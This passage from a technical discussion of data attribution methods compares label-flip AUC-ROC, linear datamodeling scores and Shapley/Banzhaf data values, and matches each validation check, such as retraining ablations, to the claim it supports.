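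### Similar AUC-ROCs, different predictions

The test can also fail to distinguish between methods. *Integrated Influence* measured AUC-ROC and the linear datamodeling score for four methods on MNIST. One was its own method, which adds up each example's influence as the labels change gradually from neutral values to the real ones.

| Method | AUC-ROC for flips | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|
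| Integrated Influence | 0.885 | 0.164 |
| Influence function | 0.869 | 0.104 |
| TRAK | 0.866 | 0.112 |
| TracIn | 0.853 | 0.138 |

The influence function ranks second at finding flips and TracIn ranks last, but their positions are reversed at predicting retrained models. With only 100 flips, the order of the AUC-ROCs could easily be due to chance. The linear datamodeling scores are based on 5,000 retrained models and differ by much more in relative terms. All four linear datamodeling scores are low, even though an AUC-ROC of 0.85 or more looks like a good result.

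The two columns come from slightly different experiments. The label-flipping test used 1,000 training images, while the test with retrained models used 5,000. The new method also needed different neutral labels for self-influence, because the usual choice isn't feasible when every training example is its own target. Its AUC-ROC of 0.885 therefore applies to this variant rather than to the version someone would use to explain a prediction.

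### Finding errors and improving the model

People usually clean a dataset to get a better model, but the scores that find the most errors may not be the ones that improve the model most. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2026 for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among its five most similar training examples. They compared data values, which average the change in performance from adding an example to different subsets of the training set. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, while the Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large ones.

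Soft performance is the share of an input's neighbours that vote for the right class, and hard performance is 1 if the right class wins the vote and 0 otherwise. If one of five neighbours has a flipped label and the other four vote correctly, correcting the flip raises soft performance from 0.8 to 1 and leaves hard performance at 1. If three of the five votes are wrong, correcting one raises soft performance from 0.4 to 0.6 and hard performance from 0 to 1. Values computed from hard performance therefore identify the labels that decide a vote, while values computed from soft performance reflect every label that disagrees with its neighbours.

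With 5% of the labels flipped, soft Shapley values had a higher F1 than hard Banzhaf values on 11 of 12 datasets. On CIFAR-10, the F1 was 0.48 for soft Shapley and 0.09 for hard Banzhaf, and on a fraud dataset it was 0.52 and 0.18. The published recall and F1 values are consistent with only about 11 flips per run, so the figures for single datasets are imprecise, but the overall pattern is clear.

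Zhang and colleagues then reversed the labels of the lowest-valued examples and tracked accuracy. With soft Shapley values, accuracy often stayed the same over the first few changes, even though many of those labels were wrong. Accuracy rose significantly with hard Banzhaf values, even though the examples were not necessarily the ones whose labels had been flipped beforehand. Part of this gain may be circular. If the same test examples were used to compute the values and measure accuracy, the hard values had already identified the labels that decided the votes on those examples. Measuring accuracy on a separate test set would rule this out.

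Influence functions were also among the best methods at finding flipped labels, but did poorly when Zhang and colleagues removed the examples with the highest values and measured how far accuracy fell. AUC-ROC weights every flip equally, whether or not the model's predictions depend on it.

### Matching the check to the claim

| Claim | Check that supports it |
|---|---|
| The scores find wrong labels | Flipped labels and human errors, compared with low-compute baselines |
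| The scores predict the effect of removing large random groups | Linear datamodeling score |
| The top-ranked examples are responsible for a prediction | Removing them, retraining, and measuring the change in that prediction |
| The scores measure how the finished model responds to an example | Further training or the proximal Bregman response |
| The scores trace a behaviour to the data that taught it | Planted triggers, with targets that contain the trigger |
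| Cleaning by the scores improves the model | Removing or correcting flagged examples, retraining, and testing on fresh data |

Removing examples and retraining is the most direct check for someone who wants to explain predictions. For example, for each of 20 test emails, the experimenter removes the 100 training emails with the highest scores, retrains with five seeds, and records the loss on the test email. That takes 100 training runs. The experimenter also needs two controls, one that removes 100 random emails with the same mix of labels and one that removes the 100 emails most similar to the test email. If removing similar emails changes the prediction just as much, the attribution scores are no better than similarity at finding the emails that influence it.

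The linear datamodeling score needs fewer runs than further training, which needs a separate run for every example it measures. The score uses the same 50 models for every target, and training each model on half the data takes about half the computation. For further training, Wei and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU-hours on 50 film reviews with 100 random data orders, though 10 or 20 orders gave most of the benefit.

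Checking whether the top-ranked training examples belong to the same category as the target is not enough to validate an attribution method, because a measure of similarity could pass without any information about the effects of training. Kwon and colleagues ran this check on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on ten types of maths problem. DataInf separated training problems of the target's type from the rest with an AUC-ROC of 1.000, compared with 0.770 for the gradient product. The check does use scores between different examples, but K and Søgaard object that examples from another class can have the most influence on a prediction, because a model also learns about a class from examples outside it.

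The 50 models for the linear datamodeling score also allow a stricter test of self-influence, if the experimenter trains them on halves of the corrupted data. Each example is then in the training data of about 25 models. The average loss on the example in the models trained without it, minus the average in the models trained with it, estimates how much training on the example lowers its own loss. The experimenter can correlate this estimate with self-influence separately for clean and flipped examples. A method that only distinguishes flipped examples from clean ones will show little correlation within either group. The experimenter should also correlate training loss with the estimate, since training loss may track these effects too, and an attribution method has to beat it here as well.
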